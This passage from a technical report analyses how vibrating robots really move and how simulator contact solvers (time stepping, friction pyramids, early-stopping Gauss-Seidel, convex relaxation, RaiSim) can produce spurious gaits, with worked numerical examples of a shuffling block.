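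The Kilobot is probably the best-known machine of this sort. It is 3.3 cm across, costs about $14 in parts, and moves on stiff legs. Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues (2013) report in *Kilobot* that two vibration motors drive it forward at about 1 cm/s, and they confirmed with high-speed video that it moves by sticking and slipping. It needs a smooth surface such as a whiteboard. *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021) describes Kilobots in an outer shell with flexible legs that are tuned to vibrate near resonance with the motors. These reached about 5 cm/s, ten times the speed of the bare robot.

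Real vibrating robots can also climb. Arbel, Buise and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanical Route for Cooperative Transport in Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, filmed 6 cm robots at 1000 frames per second on a slope of about 10 degrees. Each robot had one stiff leg and two soft ones, and the weights in the motors spun at about 250 Hz. Robots with the soft legs in front turned uphill and climbed, while those with the soft legs behind turned downhill. The stiff leg spent long periods in the air, and the soft legs skidded almost without leaving the ground.

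That frequency matters here, because it is exactly the rate at which a simulated robot vibrates if it reverses at every 2 ms time step. Real machines therefore travel, and even climb, while vibrating as fast as a robot can in a simulation with that time step. A vibrating gait is not by itself proof of an exploit, and neither is its frequency. (These machines use spinning weights, of course, and a leg motor may be unable to follow such a command.)

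Real vibrating machines can speed up, stall or reverse when someone changes a setting, so a simulated gait that does the same is not necessarily a numerical accident. In *Motility of a Model Bristle-Bot*, Cicconofri and DeSimone (2014) showed analytically that a bristle robot should reverse direction at a certain vibration frequency. Cicconofri and colleagues then tested this with a motorless 10.5 g robot that stood on two slanted paper strips on a vertically shaking plate. The theory predicts a reversal near 14 Hz. The robot moved one way below 10 Hz and the other way above 18 Hz, and the results in between were inconclusive. The experimenters kept the shaking weak enough for the robot to stay on the plate, so it did not need to hop to travel in either direction.

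Kim, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forward and Backward Motion of Milli-Bristle-Bots*, found a similar reversal at far higher frequencies in robots about a centimetre long with a piezoelectric plate on top. Forward speed peaked at 27 kHz for legs tilted at 45 degrees and at 31 kHz for legs at 60 degrees. Backward motion appeared at 70 and 75 kHz, at about a fifth of the forward speed. Their model, which used Coulomb friction with coefficients they had measured, predicted the forward and backward peaks well for the 60-degree legs. For the 45-degree legs, the region where it predicted backward motion did not match the experiment.

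Kim and colleagues also show that speed cannot exceed the vibration frequency times the largest distance the body can move while the feet stick. For their robot with 60-degree legs at 31 kHz, this limit is about 42 m/s, which is correct but too high to help check a suspicious gait. A more useful check is their result that, in steady motion on level ground, the foot must stop or slide backwards at some point in every cycle. Otherwise, friction would always act backwards and slow the robot down. This argument depends only on the direction of friction, so it should also hold for a simulated foot.

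Industrial conveyors provide the most systematic measurements. *Fluctuation-induced transport. From the very small to the very large scales* (2017) sorts them into sliding conveyors, which shake horizontally and unevenly, ratcheting conveyors, which shake vertically, and throwing conveyors, which toss the material forwards. In *Reversing a granular flow on a vibratory conveyor* (2003), Grochowski, Walzel and colleagues moved about 300,000 glass beads around a ring-shaped tray by vibrating it so that each part traced a small vertical circle. Transport began when the tray's peak acceleration reached 0.45 times gravity, well before the beads could leave the tray. The speed peaked at 1.2 times gravity, the flow ran backwards between 2.6 and 3.8, and a second peak followed at 4.2.

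The highest observed speed was half the speed of the tray, whatever the amplitude. If the first peak reaches that limit, a tray with an amplitude of 1.7 mm would run at roughly 13 Hz and carry the beads at roughly 7 cm/s. Factors other than friction with the tray also influenced the result. A single glass bead, which bounces well, always moved in the same direction, while a rubber fingertip filled with sand reversed direction much as the bulk material did.

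### Vibration loosens real contacts

Vibration can also weaken friction without pushing the body in any particular direction. *Friction weakening by mechanical vibrations* (2018) reports an experiment in which a slider was pulled across a vibrating surface. The pulling force rose and fell as the slider stuck and slipped, and stronger vibration reduced this variation until it disappeared. The effect depended on the vibration's peak velocity, regardless of how fast the slider was pulled. For paper on paper at 300 Hz, the critical peak velocity was about 200 micrometres per second. This corresponds to an amplitude of about 0.1 micrometres and a peak acceleration of about 4% of gravity, so vibration can weaken friction even when it is far too weak to separate the surfaces.

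Vibration can lower apparent friction without lowering the friction coefficient. *Reduction of friction by normal oscillations. I. Influence of contact stiffness* (2016) analyses an elastic contact that oscillates perpendicular to the surface. As the amplitude grows, the force needed to start sliding falls, and it reaches zero when the contact begins to open during part of the cycle. The companion paper, *Reduction of friction by normal oscillations. II. In-plane system dynamics* (2016), stresses that the analysis assumes Coulomb's law with a constant coefficient at the contact point, so the body slips because the load on the contact is briefly low.

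A simulated foot may therefore be behaving realistically when it vibrates and then slides under a force that should be too small to move it. The simulator affects how much the foot slides, and one small example is enough to calculate that effect.

### A block that shuffles forward

The rest of this section is derived from the equations of contact and does not describe any reported gait.

A 1 kg block rests on a level floor, with $g = 10$ m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.5. A mechanism inside it, such as a moving weight, switches the normal force between 2 N and 18 N every 2 ms, so the average is 10 N, the block's weight. The mechanism also pushes the block forwards with 5 N while the normal force is 2 N, and backwards with 5 N while it is 18 N. One cycle takes 4 ms, so the block vibrates at 250 Hz.

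Coulomb's law in continuous time gives the following motion, starting from rest.

1. In the light phase, friction can supply at most $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ N. The net force is $5 - 1 = 4$ N, so after 2 ms the block moves at $4 \times 0.002 = 0.008$ m/s and has covered $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.002^2 = 8.0$ micrometres.
2. In the heavy phase, friction can supply $0.5 \times 18 = 9$ N. While the block still slides forwards, the backward push and friction both slow it, with $5 + 9 = 14$ N. It stops after $0.008/14 = 0.57$ ms, having covered another $0.008^2/(2 \times 14) = 2.3$ micrometres.
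3. For the remaining 1.43 ms the backward push of 5 N is below the friction limit of 9 N, so the block sticks.

The block advances 10.3 micrometres per cycle, or 2.6 mm/s, and ends the cycle at rest.

A time-stepping method can compute the same motion with a 2 ms step. We assume that it applies both contact laws exactly at each step and that the forces switch at the step boundaries.

1. In the light step, the push adds $5 \times 0.002 = 0.010$ m/s and friction removes $1 \times 0.002 = 0.002$ m/s. The new velocity is 0.008 m/s, and the simulator moves the block by $0.008 \times 0.002 = 16$ micrometres.
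2. In the heavy step, the free velocity is $0.008 - 0.010 = -0.002$ m/s. Friction could change it by up to $9 \times 0.002 = 0.018$ m/s, so the solver brings the block to rest. The block moves by $0 \times 0.002 = 0$.

The simulated block advances 16 micrometres per cycle.

With a 1 ms step, the velocities in the light phase are 0.004 and 0.008 m/s, so the block moves $4 + 8 = 12$ micrometres. The first heavy step has a free velocity of $0.008 - 0.005 = 0.003$ m/s, and friction can remove up to 0.009 m/s, so the block stops at once and the total stays at 12 micrometres.

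With a 0.5 ms time step, the block moves at 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008 m/s in the four steps of the light phase, covering 10 micrometres. In the first heavy step the free velocity is 0.0055 m/s and friction removes only 0.0045 m/s, so the block keeps moving at 0.001 m/s and covers another 0.5 micrometres. It stops in the next step, after travelling 10.5 micrometres in total.

The direction of travel is physical, since the exact motion also goes forwards. With a 2 ms time step, about a third of the distance travelled (5.7 of 16 micrometres) is not physical.

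The simulated velocities are correct at every step boundary, 0.008 m/s after the light phase and zero after the heavy one. The average friction force over the heavy phase is also correct, at 1 N forwards in both calculations. But the simulator loses the timing of the force within that phase. Real friction acts backwards at 9 N for 0.57 ms and then holds the block with 5 N forwards, whereas the solver spreads the same total impulse evenly over 2 ms. In effect, the simulated block takes the whole phase to stop instead of 0.57 ms. Averaging the old and new velocities in the position update would not help, because that also gives 8 + 8 = 16 micrometres.

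As long as friction can hold the block through the heavy phase, this error has a limit. Let $a_1$ be the acceleration in the light phase and $a_2$ the deceleration in the heavy phase. With one step per phase, the simulator multiplies the true travel by

$$\frac{2}{1 + a_1/a_2}.$$

This is 1.56 in the example and can never exceed 2.

Harder shaking removes the limit. If the push is 20 N each way, more than even the heavy contact can hold, a real block stops partway through the heavy phase and slides backwards for the rest of it. After a few cycles it settles into gaining 23.8 micrometres per cycle. With even harder pushes, the gain levels off at about 24 micrometres.

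The simulated block moves forward without sliding back. In the 2 ms light step it reaches $(20 - 1) \times 0.002 = 0.038$ m/s and moves 76 micrometres. In the heavy step the backward push removes 0.040 m/s, most of which goes into stopping the block. This leaves a free velocity of only $-0.002$ m/s, which friction easily cancels. The block sticks because the solver computes friction only from the state at the end of the step, when the block is nearly at rest. The same thing happens however hard the push is, so the simulated block gains 4 micrometres per cycle for every extra newton, while the real one gains almost nothing. An optimizer that scores distance would tend to favor shaking as hard as the joints allow, unless the score also penalizes effort.

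With a 1 ms step, the same 20 N drive settles at 24 micrometres per cycle, very close to the exact result. At 2 ms, the travel far exceeds the exact result because the simulator solves for contact only once in each half of the cycle, as it does for any motion that reverses at every time step.

### The same block on a slope

If the floor is tilted by 10 degrees, gravity pulls the block downhill with $10 \sin 10° = 1.74$ N, and the average normal force falls to $10 \cos 10° = 9.85$ N. The normal force still swings by 8 N either way, so it alternates between 1.85 and 17.85 N, and the friction limit alternates between 0.92 and 8.92 N.

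With the 5 N drive, the net uphill force in the light phase is $5 - 1.74 - 0.92 = 2.34$ N. The block reaches 0.0047 m/s and climbs 4.7 micrometres. In the heavy phase, a net downhill force of $5 + 1.74 + 8.92 = 15.66$ N stops it within 0.30 ms, after it climbs another 0.7 micrometres. Friction can then hold the block, because the drive and gravity total 6.74 N downhill, which is below the friction limit of 8.92 N. The block therefore climbs 5.4 micrometres per cycle.

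In general, the block climbs without slipping back if the push $F$ satisfies

$$mg\sin\alpha + \mu N_{\text{light}} < F \le \mu N_{\text{heavy}} - mg\sin\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the angle of the slope. The left side is the force needed to start uphill in the light phase, and the right side is the most that the heavy contact can hold. In the example, $F$ must lie between 2.66 and 7.19 N. A push somewhat above the upper value still gives a net climb, with some slipping back in each cycle, but above about 16 N a real block goes downhill. It is then sliding almost all the time, so friction has little chance to hold it.

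The time-stepping method with a 2 ms step has the same lower limit on the push but no upper limit. If $\mu(N_{\text{heavy}} - N_{\text{light}})$ is at least $2mg\sin\alpha$, as it is here (8 N against 3.5 N), the solver stops the block at the end of every heavy step, however hard the push. With a 20 N push, the real block slides down 5.4 micrometres per cycle, while the simulated one climbs 69 micrometres. The simulation error reverses the direction of travel, and such climbing would count as an exploit in the full sense.

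The table collects the results, in micrometres per cycle, once the motion has settled. Positive numbers mean forwards or uphill.

| Floor and drive | Exact | 2 ms step | 1 ms step | 0.5 ms step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, 5 N | 10.3 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Level, 20 N | 23.8 | 76.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| 10° slope, 5 N | 5.4 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 10° slope, 20 N | −5.4 | 69.4 | 13.6 | 13.7 |

Halving the time step once and looking for a change can miss an error, as the last row shows. Going from 1 ms to 0.5 ms barely changes the climb, even though the block should slide down. The same calculation with a 0.25 ms step still gives a climb of 1.7 micrometres. The block slides down, by 3.0 micrometres, only when the step is reduced to 0.1 ms.

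There is one thing that this error cannot do. In any repeating gait on a single flat slope, the average friction force must equal $mg\sin\alpha$ and the average normal force $mg\cos\alpha$. Friction never exceeds $\mu$ times the load, so the robot cannot climb unless

$$\tan\alpha \le \mu.$$

For a coefficient of 0.5, the steepest possible slope is 26.6 degrees. The same calculation applies to a simulator that keeps friction within its limit at every step, even if it handles timing badly. On a vertical wall, the average normal force is zero if nothing presses the robot against the wall, so there is no friction to turn vibration into climbing. Something else must therefore have helped the robots in the game NERO that wiggled up walls, such as a wrong contact force or a forward command that the engine applied as an external force pushing them into the wall.

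A gripper can supply the missing normal force by squeezing, and a real device has used this to move objects straight up. *Vertical Vibratory Transport of Grasped Parts Using Impacts* (2025) explains that this is difficult because gravity makes the part slip down more easily than up. The surface must therefore accelerate upwards more gently to keep the part stuck to it, and downwards more sharply to make the part slip. The device uses impacts between rigid bodies to accelerate the surface sharply enough.

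### A foot that misses its friction for a whole step

The block never left the floor, but a foot that hops, even by a few micrometres, can gain from a different error, which occurs because the simulator lists contacts only once per step. If the foot is just above the floor when the simulator makes the list, and the list includes only bodies that touch or overlap, the foot receives no normal force or friction until the next step.

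The falling block from the first section starts a step at rest 10 micrometres above a level floor, and this time a constant 5 N force also pushes it forwards. In exact motion it lands after 1.41 ms with a downward speed of 0.0141 m/s, having moved forwards 5 micrometres and reached a forward speed of 0.0071 m/s. If it does not bounce, the landing produces a normal impulse of 0.0141 N·s. Friction during the landing can supply a backward impulse of up to half that, which is just enough to stop the block. The 5 N push then equals the friction limit, so the block stays where it landed, 5 micrometres forward of where it started.

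If a simulator with a 2 ms step has no entry for this contact, the block reaches 0.010 m/s and moves 20 micrometres forwards during the step. It also drops 40 micrometres and ends the step 30 micrometres inside the floor. In the next step the solver must stop the fall, carry the weight and perhaps remove the overlap. The normal impulse is then at least 0.040 N·s, or 0.055 N·s if the solver removes all of the overlap in that step. This makes friction strong enough to stop the block immediately, but it acts one step late and does not reverse the 20 micrometres of travel.

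For this to become a gait, the foot must be above the floor at the start of every forward step and touching it during every backward step. The controller could lift the foot at the right moments, or the simulator could throw it upward when correcting an overlap with the floor. Such corrections might explain why the vibrating soft robots drift sideways, but Lehman and colleagues do not confirm this.

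Many simulators can avoid this omission. As Beker and colleagues describe it, collision detection can also list pairs of bodies that are merely nearby, within a distance called the contact margin. To catch every landing, the margin must be at least the distance a foot can drop in one step. For a foot moving down at 0.1 m/s with a 2 ms step, that is about 0.2 mm, plus 0.04 mm for gravity.

What the margin does to friction depends on how the solver treats a contact that is on the list but still open. If it uses the gap, as in the condition $d/\Delta t + v_n^+ \ge 0$ from the first section, the block in the example may descend at no more than 0.005 m/s. The normal impulse is $0.020 - 0.005 = 0.015$ N·s, and friction can remove 0.0075 m/s of the 0.010 m/s that the push adds. The block moves forwards at 0.0025 m/s and covers 5 micrometres, which matches the exact result. (The match is a coincidence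 of these numbers, since the solver still spreads the friction over the whole step.)

If the solver instead treats every listed contact as closed, it stops the fall and leaves the block hovering 10 micrometres above the floor with full friction. The block then does not move forwards, but a controller could still exploit the error, because it gives grip to a foot that is in the air during the half of the cycle when the controller pushes off. A wide margin therefore corrects the missing friction only if the solver also accounts for the gap.

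## Solvers based on complementarity and friction cones

The shuffling block in the previous section travelled too far even though its solver applied both contact laws exactly. Most engines only approximate these laws so that they can solve the contact problem in the time available. They change the shape of the friction cone, stop before they reach a solution, or alter the law for the normal direction. Each shortcut adds its own error to the error from the time step.

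An error in friction does not always produce travel. Suppose a foot slides back and forth along a straight line under a constant load, equally fast both ways. If the simulated friction on the way back is the exact reverse of the friction on the way out, the two impulses cancel, even if both are wrong. Travel requires an error that differs between the two halves of the cycle, or a path that is not straight. The measurements in this section come from sliding cubes and standing robots, while the travel distances for an oscillating foot or block are calculated from the equations.

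### Friction pyramids

The simplest pyramid for an LCP solver limits friction separately along two horizontal axes:

$$|\lambda_x| \le \mu\lambda_n, \qquad |\lambda_y| \le \mu\lambda_n.$$

Le Lidec and colleagues describe this four-sided pyramid. According to Beker and colleagues, Bullet's sequential-impulse solver and the QuickStep solver of Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) also limit each friction component separately. Seen from above, the allowed forces fill a square around the correct circle. The limit is correct along either axis, but along the diagonal both components can reach their limits at once, so friction can reach $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times the correct limit. A foot that presses down with 10 N on a floor with $\mu = 0.5$ can then get up to 7.1 N of friction instead of 5 N.

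A second form puts the pyramid inside the cone. Beker and colleagues build the friction impulse from $K$ pushes $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ along evenly spaced horizontal directions $\hat t_k$, with the conditions

$$0 \le \lambda_k \;\perp\; \beta + \hat t_k \cdot v_t^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le \beta \;\perp\; \mu\lambda_n - \sum_k \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

If the foot slides, the extra unknown $\beta$ is positive, the pushes must add up to the full limit, and only the direction that best opposes the motion can carry friction (or two neighbouring directions, if they tie). If the foot sticks, $\beta$ is zero and any combination within the limit is allowed. With four directions, the strongest diagonal force on the 10 N foot consists of two perpendicular pushes of 2.5 N, which together give only 3.5 N, or 0.71 of the correct limit. With $K$ directions, friction is weakest midway between two neighbouring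 directions, where it can reach only $\cos(\pi/K)$ of the limit. This fraction rises to 0.92 for eight directions, but each extra direction adds an unknown.

Both pyramids also point friction in the wrong direction. With $g = 10$ m/s², a real block that starts on the same floor at 1 m/s, 20 degrees off the x-axis, slides 100 mm in a straight line. With separate limits on the two axes, friction reduces both velocity components at the same rate, so the smaller one reaches zero first and the block ends up 7.6 degrees off the axis. With the four-sided inscribed pyramid, friction acts on the larger component alone until the two are equal, and the block ends up 33 degrees off the axis. Le Lidec and colleagues saw this kind of error in a simulation with a linearized cone, where a cube sliding along a plane drifted sideways.

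Both pyramids are symmetric, so friction reverses exactly when a foot reverses its sliding direction. A straight back-and-forth stroke under constant load therefore produces no net push from the pyramid. If the load varies over the cycle, the pyramid can change the strength and direction of the resulting push but does not cause it.

A foot that moves around a triangle can get a net push from friction, depending on the shape of the friction cone. Suppose the foot traces an equilateral triangle at constant speed and under constant load, attached to a body heavy enough to move steadily throughout. With the round cone, friction is equally strong and lasts equally long on each side, so the three forces, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero.

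With separate friction limits on the two axes, a foot can propel the body by tracing a triangle, moving at 15, 135 and 255 degrees to the x-axis in turn. Each side has a component along both axes, so both friction components are at their limits and only their signs matter. In units of $\mu\lambda_n$, the friction impulses per step on the three sides are $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first and third cancel, which leaves $(1,-1)$. Averaged over the cycle, the floor pushes the body with $\sqrt{2}/3 = 0.47$ of the friction limit, or 2.4 N in the example. The body speeds up until its own motion changes the signs, which happens at 37% of the foot's speed. A foot moving at 0.1 m/s would therefore move the body at 37 mm/s, whereas on a real floor with Coulomb friction the body would stay where it was. With the inscribed pyramid, the same triangle produces half the force in the opposite direction.

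With a 2 ms time step, a foot can complete such a triangle in three time steps, or about 167 times a second. But the calculation does not depend on the time step, so a shorter one would not reduce the drift. A robot confined to a vertical plane cannot exploit the error, because its feet can slide along only one horizontal direction. An engine would also avoid the error if it aligned its friction axes with the direction of sliding.

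Separate limits also let a robot climb steeper slopes. As shown in the previous section, no repeating gait can climb a slope steeper than $\tan\alpha = \mu$ if friction stays within its limit. With separate limits, a robot that heads up the slope along the diagonal of the friction axes can reach $\tan\alpha = 1.41\mu$, even without vibrating. For $\mu = 0.5$, this raises the maximum slope from 26.6 to 35.3 degrees.

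### Solvers that stop early

Some engines can solve an LCP completely with pivoting methods, but many default to projected Gauss-Seidel, which visits the contacts one at a time. At each contact it computes the velocity that the current impulses would produce, and changes this contact's own impulse to correct it:

$$\lambda_n \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_n - \frac{d/\Delta t + v_n}{G_{nn}}\right),$$

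where $G_{nn}$ is the change in normal velocity per unit of normal impulse at that contact. It treats friction in the same way and then cuts it back to the limit $\mu\lambda_n$. Correcting one contact disturbs the others, so the solver sweeps through the whole list repeatedly. Beker and colleagues note that real-time applications typically stop it after a fixed number of iterations.

For example, a uniform 1 kg rod lies on two feet, one at each end, and each foot should carry 5 N. Pushing one end up makes the other drop by half as much. Starting from zero, the solver gives the first foot 2.5 N, enough to stop that end alone, and then gives the second foot 3.75 N because the first push has tipped the rod onto it. A second sweep gives 4.4 and 4.7 N, and a third gives 4.8 and 4.9 N. If the solver stops after one sweep, the foot it visits last has 1.5 times the grip of the other, only because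 of its place in the list.

The rod is an easy case because each sweep divides the error by four. Convergence is slower when contacts influence each other strongly or masses differ widely. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, the solvers that work contact by contact failed to converge within the iteration limit, and the motion became unrealistic. In tests with a standing quadruped, a standing humanoid and a robot hand, projected Gauss-Seidel reached moderate accuracy fairly quickly but stalled before reaching high accuracy in the more complex scenes.

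A warm start, in which the solver begins with the impulses from the previous time step, usually helps. Those impulses are nearly right for a robot that is standing or walking slowly, so a few sweeps per time step are enough, and the remaining error keeps shrinking from one time step to the next. When the load on a foot changes at every time step, the previous impulses are always a bad initial guess.

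The effect on the load is easy to estimate. Suppose the available sweeps leave a fraction $\rho$ of the initial error, and ignore the small vertical velocity that each error leaves behind. The computed load $\hat N_k$ at step $k$ is then a mixture of the true load and the last computed one:

$$\hat N_k = (1-\rho)\,N_k + \rho\,\hat N_{k-1}.$$

This formula smooths the load over time. If the true load alternates between 2 and 18 N, as it did under the shuffling block, the formula multiplies the swing by $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.25$, the computed load alternates between 5.2 and 14.8 N. If the load stays constant for ten steps before it changes, the error falls below 2% after three steps.

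Smoothing of this kind hinders a vibrating gait. The block travels because its foot grips less in the light phase, and reducing the variation in computed load reduces that difference in grip. An unconverged solver therefore does not necessarily exaggerate such a gait, and adding iterations could make the gait faster.

The order of the contacts matters more when the load changes rapidly, because the load changes again before the solver can even out the difference between the first foot and the last. If this difference is the same in both halves of the cycle, a symmetric stroke still produces no net travel. It could do so only if the contact order changed in time with the stroke, for instance because feet enter and leave the contact list in every cycle.

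A warm start can also preserve forces that should not be there. In simulations of a cube resting on four corners, Le Lidec and colleagues found that Gauss-Seidel-type solvers left friction forces that pulled the corners apart. These forces cancel, so they do not move the cube. But if the load on one corner suddenly drops, the solver reduces friction there and not at the opposite corner, which could push the cube sideways unless enough sweeps follow to correct it.

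A solver's result can still depend on earlier time steps even when the solver fully converges. Beker and colleagues point out that Coulomb friction can allow several motions for the same state, and that the starting guess and the order of the contacts then determine which one the solver returns.

### A friction limit that lags behind the load

A solver needs a normal impulse to set the friction limit. In one scheme that Beker and colleagues describe, the solver updates the normal impulse first and uses the new value for the limit, so no lag remains once it has converged. An engine could instead reuse the value from the previous step:

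$$\|\lambda_{t,k}\| \le \mu\,\lambda_{n,k-1}.$$

A warm-started solver that handles friction before normal impulses would have this lag in its first sweep, and a few sweeps would only partly correct it. Whether a particular engine has the lag depends on its code and settings, so the calculation below applies to the scheme and not to any named engine.

When the load alternates at every step, a lag of one step swaps the friction limits of the light and heavy steps. The 1 kg block from the previous section pushes forwards with 5 N under a load of 2 N, and backwards with 5 N under a load of 18 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the lag allows up to 9 N of friction in the light step and only 1 N in the heavy step.

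1. In the heavy step, the net force is $5 - 1 = 4$ N backwards. The block reaches 0.008 m/s and slides 16 micrometres backwards.
2. In the light step, the forward push would leave the block moving forwards at 0.002 m/s, and friction easily stops it.

The simulated block retreats by 16 micrometres per cycle, whereas a real block advances by 10.3. With a 20 N push, the simulated block retreats by 76 micrometres instead of advancing by 23.8.

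The lag causes a much smaller error when the oscillation is at the control rate. If the same block reverses every 20 ms, or ten time steps, the friction limit is wrong only in the first step of each half cycle. The block then advances 0.91 mm per cycle instead of the correct 1.03 mm. Therefore, if a gait changes direction when the solver's treatment of the friction limit is changed, its loads must vary from one time step to the next, or almost that quickly.

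This scheme is also weak at landing, because a foot that was in the air had no normal impulse and so has no friction during its first time step on the floor. A foot that stays down for two time steps at a time could slide forwards freely in the first and push off in the second.

Stopping the solver early does not let a robot climb a steeper slope than the friction coefficient allows, and neither does a one-step lag in the friction limits. Beker and colleagues note that projected Gauss-Seidel keeps every impulse inside the friction cone even when it stops early. A lag only moves each friction limit to the next step, so the limits still add up to the same total over a repeating cycle.

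### How a convex relaxation lifts a sliding foot

A convex relaxation keeps the round friction cone but changes what happens in the normal direction. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the friction cone, and let $\mathcal{K}^*$ be the set of velocities that rise at least $\mu$ times as fast as they slide, $v_n \ge \mu\|v_t\|$. The relaxation replaces both contact laws by a single condition:

$$\mathcal{K} \ni \lambda \;\perp\; v^+ + \frac{d}{\Delta t}\,\hat n \in \mathcal{K}^*,$$

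where $\hat n$ is the contact normal. For a foot that slides under load, friction points against the motion with strength $\mu\lambda_n$. Because the product of the two sides must be zero,

$$\lambda_n\left(v_n^+ + \frac{d}{\Delta t}\right) - \mu\lambda_n\|v_t^+\| = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_n^+ + \frac{d}{\Delta t} = \mu\|v_t^+\|.$$

A foot that begins to slide while it touches the floor, with $d = 0$, must therefore leave the floor at $\mu$ times its sliding speed. This is lift-off. In steady sliding the foot stops rising, so $v_n^+ = 0$, and it hovers at a height of

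$$d = \mu\|v_t^+\|\,\Delta t.$$

The gap is $\mu$ times the distance the foot slides in one step, $\|v_t^+\|\Delta t$. Le Lidec and colleagues credit this result to the mathematician Mihai Anitescu. For a foot sliding at 1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 1 and a 2 ms step, the gap is 2 mm. For the shuffling block, which slides about 16 micrometres in a step, it is about 8 micrometres.

Le Lidec and colleagues measured the effect with a 1 kg cube on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4, dragged by a force that grew from 0 to 20 N in one second. Under the relaxation, the sliding cube's height above the floor and its deviation from an accurate reference path both grew in proportion to the time step. They add that researchers still disagree about whether lift-off matters in robotics. The relaxation leaves no gap under a sticking foot, because the foot's sliding speed is zero.

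Lift-off is more violent when sliding starts suddenly. The foot must then gain its full upward speed within a single step, and part of the energy that the sliding motion loses goes into upward motion instead of heat. A block that starts at 1 m/s on a floor with $\mu = 0.5$ is, after one 2 ms step, moving forwards at 0.79 m/s and upwards at 0.40 m/s. It then flies for about 0.08 s without friction. Le Lidec and colleagues saw a cube bounce in this way after they set it moving along a plane, and the energy it lost differed significantly from the correct value. (MuJoCo and Drake also add regularization, which would probably soften such jumps and which causes creep at sticking contacts.)

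A vibrating foot starts a new slide every half cycle. Under the law, its height depends on how fast it slides, regardless of direction. If its sliding speed rises and falls smoothly over many time steps, the foot rises and falls twice per cycle. If it moves at equal speed in each direction and reverses at every step, it hovers at a constant height. In both cases the law gives the same heights for the forward and backward strokes, so a symmetric stroke under a steady load does not produce travel.

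In an asymmetric stroke, the faster half lifts the foot higher. A robot that can only push horizontally would then vary the load on its feet, which would not happen on a real level floor. Whether this helps the robot depends on the timing. Bouncing can weaken the grip during the fast forward stroke, but a foot still in the air when the backward stroke begins loses grip then too.

The shuffling block shows how this works when the load varies as well. Assume that the relaxation applies without regularization, that the block's vertical and horizontal motions do not influence each other except through contact, and that the engine keeps a contact on its list while the gap is open. For a block of mass $m$ that slides under load, the condition gives

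$$v_t^+ = \frac{v_{f,t} + \mu\,(v_{f,n} + d/\Delta t)}{1 + \mu^2},$$

where $v_{f,t}$ and $v_{f,n}$ are the free velocities in the direction of sliding and upwards. With a 5 N push and a 2 ms step, the block settles into sliding at 0.0053 m/s in every light step and sticking in every heavy one, so it gains 10.7 micrometres per cycle. The exact contact laws gave 16 micrometres for the same step, because there the block lost no speed to lift-off.

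With pushes above 13 N, the block also slides back in each heavy step. Its travel then stays at

$$\frac{(N_{\text{heavy}} - N_{\text{light}})\,\Delta t^2}{4\mu m} = 32 \text{ micrometres per cycle},$$

however hard it pushes. The block now bounces just enough for the floor to carry 10 N in both steps instead of 2 and 18 N. In the previous section, a solver with the exact contact laws rewarded harder pushes without limit.

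The table compares the schemes for the block with a 2 ms step, in micrometres per cycle. Positive numbers mean forwards or uphill.

| Floor and drive | Continuous time | Exact contact laws | Lagged friction limit | Convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, 5 N | 10.3 | 16.0 | −16.0 | 10.7 |
| Level, 20 N | 23.8 | 76.0 | −76.0 | 32.0 |
| 10° slope, 5 N | 5.4 | 9.4 | −23.2 | 6.2 |
| 10° slope, 20 N | −5.4 | 69.4 | −83.2 | 18.1 |

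The relaxation comes closest to the true motion in every row, but it still lets the block climb a slope that it should slide down. The close agreement in the first row is partly luck, since two errors offset each other. With only one block and one contact, it would be wrong to conclude that engines with convex relaxations are generally safer to train in, or to assume that a solver with more accurate contact laws leaves less room for a vibrating gait.

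### RaiSim's altered friction direction

RaiSim's solver prevents lift-off by requiring a sliding contact to have zero normal velocity. It then minimizes the same quantity as the convex relaxation among the impulses that remain. Le Lidec and colleagues show that friction no longer points exactly against the motion as a result. For a sliding contact their formula amounts to

$$\lambda_t = -a\,v_t^+ - \frac{\mu^2\lambda_n}{G_{nn}}\,G_{nt},$$

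where $a$ is a positive number that brings friction to its limit, and $G_{nt}$ gives the horizontal velocity that a unit of upward impulse produces at the foot. It is zero for a block pushed up through its centre. For a foot on a slanted leg it usually is not, because pushing the foot up also moves it sideways.

Le Lidec and colleagues found that RaiSim's contact model made a dragged cube slide too fast and dissipate too little energy. The model still came closer to the correct energy loss than the convex relaxation did.

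The last term in the formula does not change sign when the foot reverses, so this error can make the robot travel even when the foot moves back and forth along a straight line. Suppose a leg slants forwards or backwards, so that $G_{nt}$ points along the robot's length, and the foot slides from side to side under a constant load. Friction then has the same component along the robot's length on both strokes, so it does not cancel. Its size is $\mu\,\|G_{nt}\|/G_{nn}$ times the friction limit. If $\mu = 0.5$ and an upward push moves the foot half as fast horizontally as vertically, this component is a quarter of the friction limit. A foot with a 10 N load would receive a steady 1.25 N along the robot's length.

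A forward-and-back stroke of the same foot would gain nothing, because friction could then point only forwards or backwards and would stay at its limit. With two legs slanted in opposite directions, the sideways strokes could also cancel each other. Like the pyramid error, this error does not shrink as the time step gets smaller. The effect is a prediction from the formula for a foot whose path is fixed in advance, and a trained policy would still have to find the motion.

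### Solvers for the exact contact laws

Exact formulations remove lift-off with a correction term named after Géry de Saxcé. Before they apply the cone condition, they add $\mu$ times the sliding speed to the normal velocity:

$$\mathcal{K} \ni \lambda \;\perp\; v^+ + \left(\frac{d}{\Delta t} + \mu\|v_t^+\|\right)\hat n \in \mathcal{K}^*.$$

Membership in $\mathcal{K}^*$ now requires $d/\Delta t + v_n^+ + \mu\|v_t^+\| \ge \mu\|v_t^+\|$. The sliding terms cancel, leaving the Signorini condition, so a foot can slide without rising. Friction still opposes sliding, and its limit is still the same in every tangential direction.

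The resulting problem is nonconvex, and Beker and colleagues say that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. A solution exists whenever some motion of the robot would open all the contacts quickly enough, but a body wedged between two walls may have no such motion. There may also be several solutions, and the usual methods are not guaranteed to find any of them.

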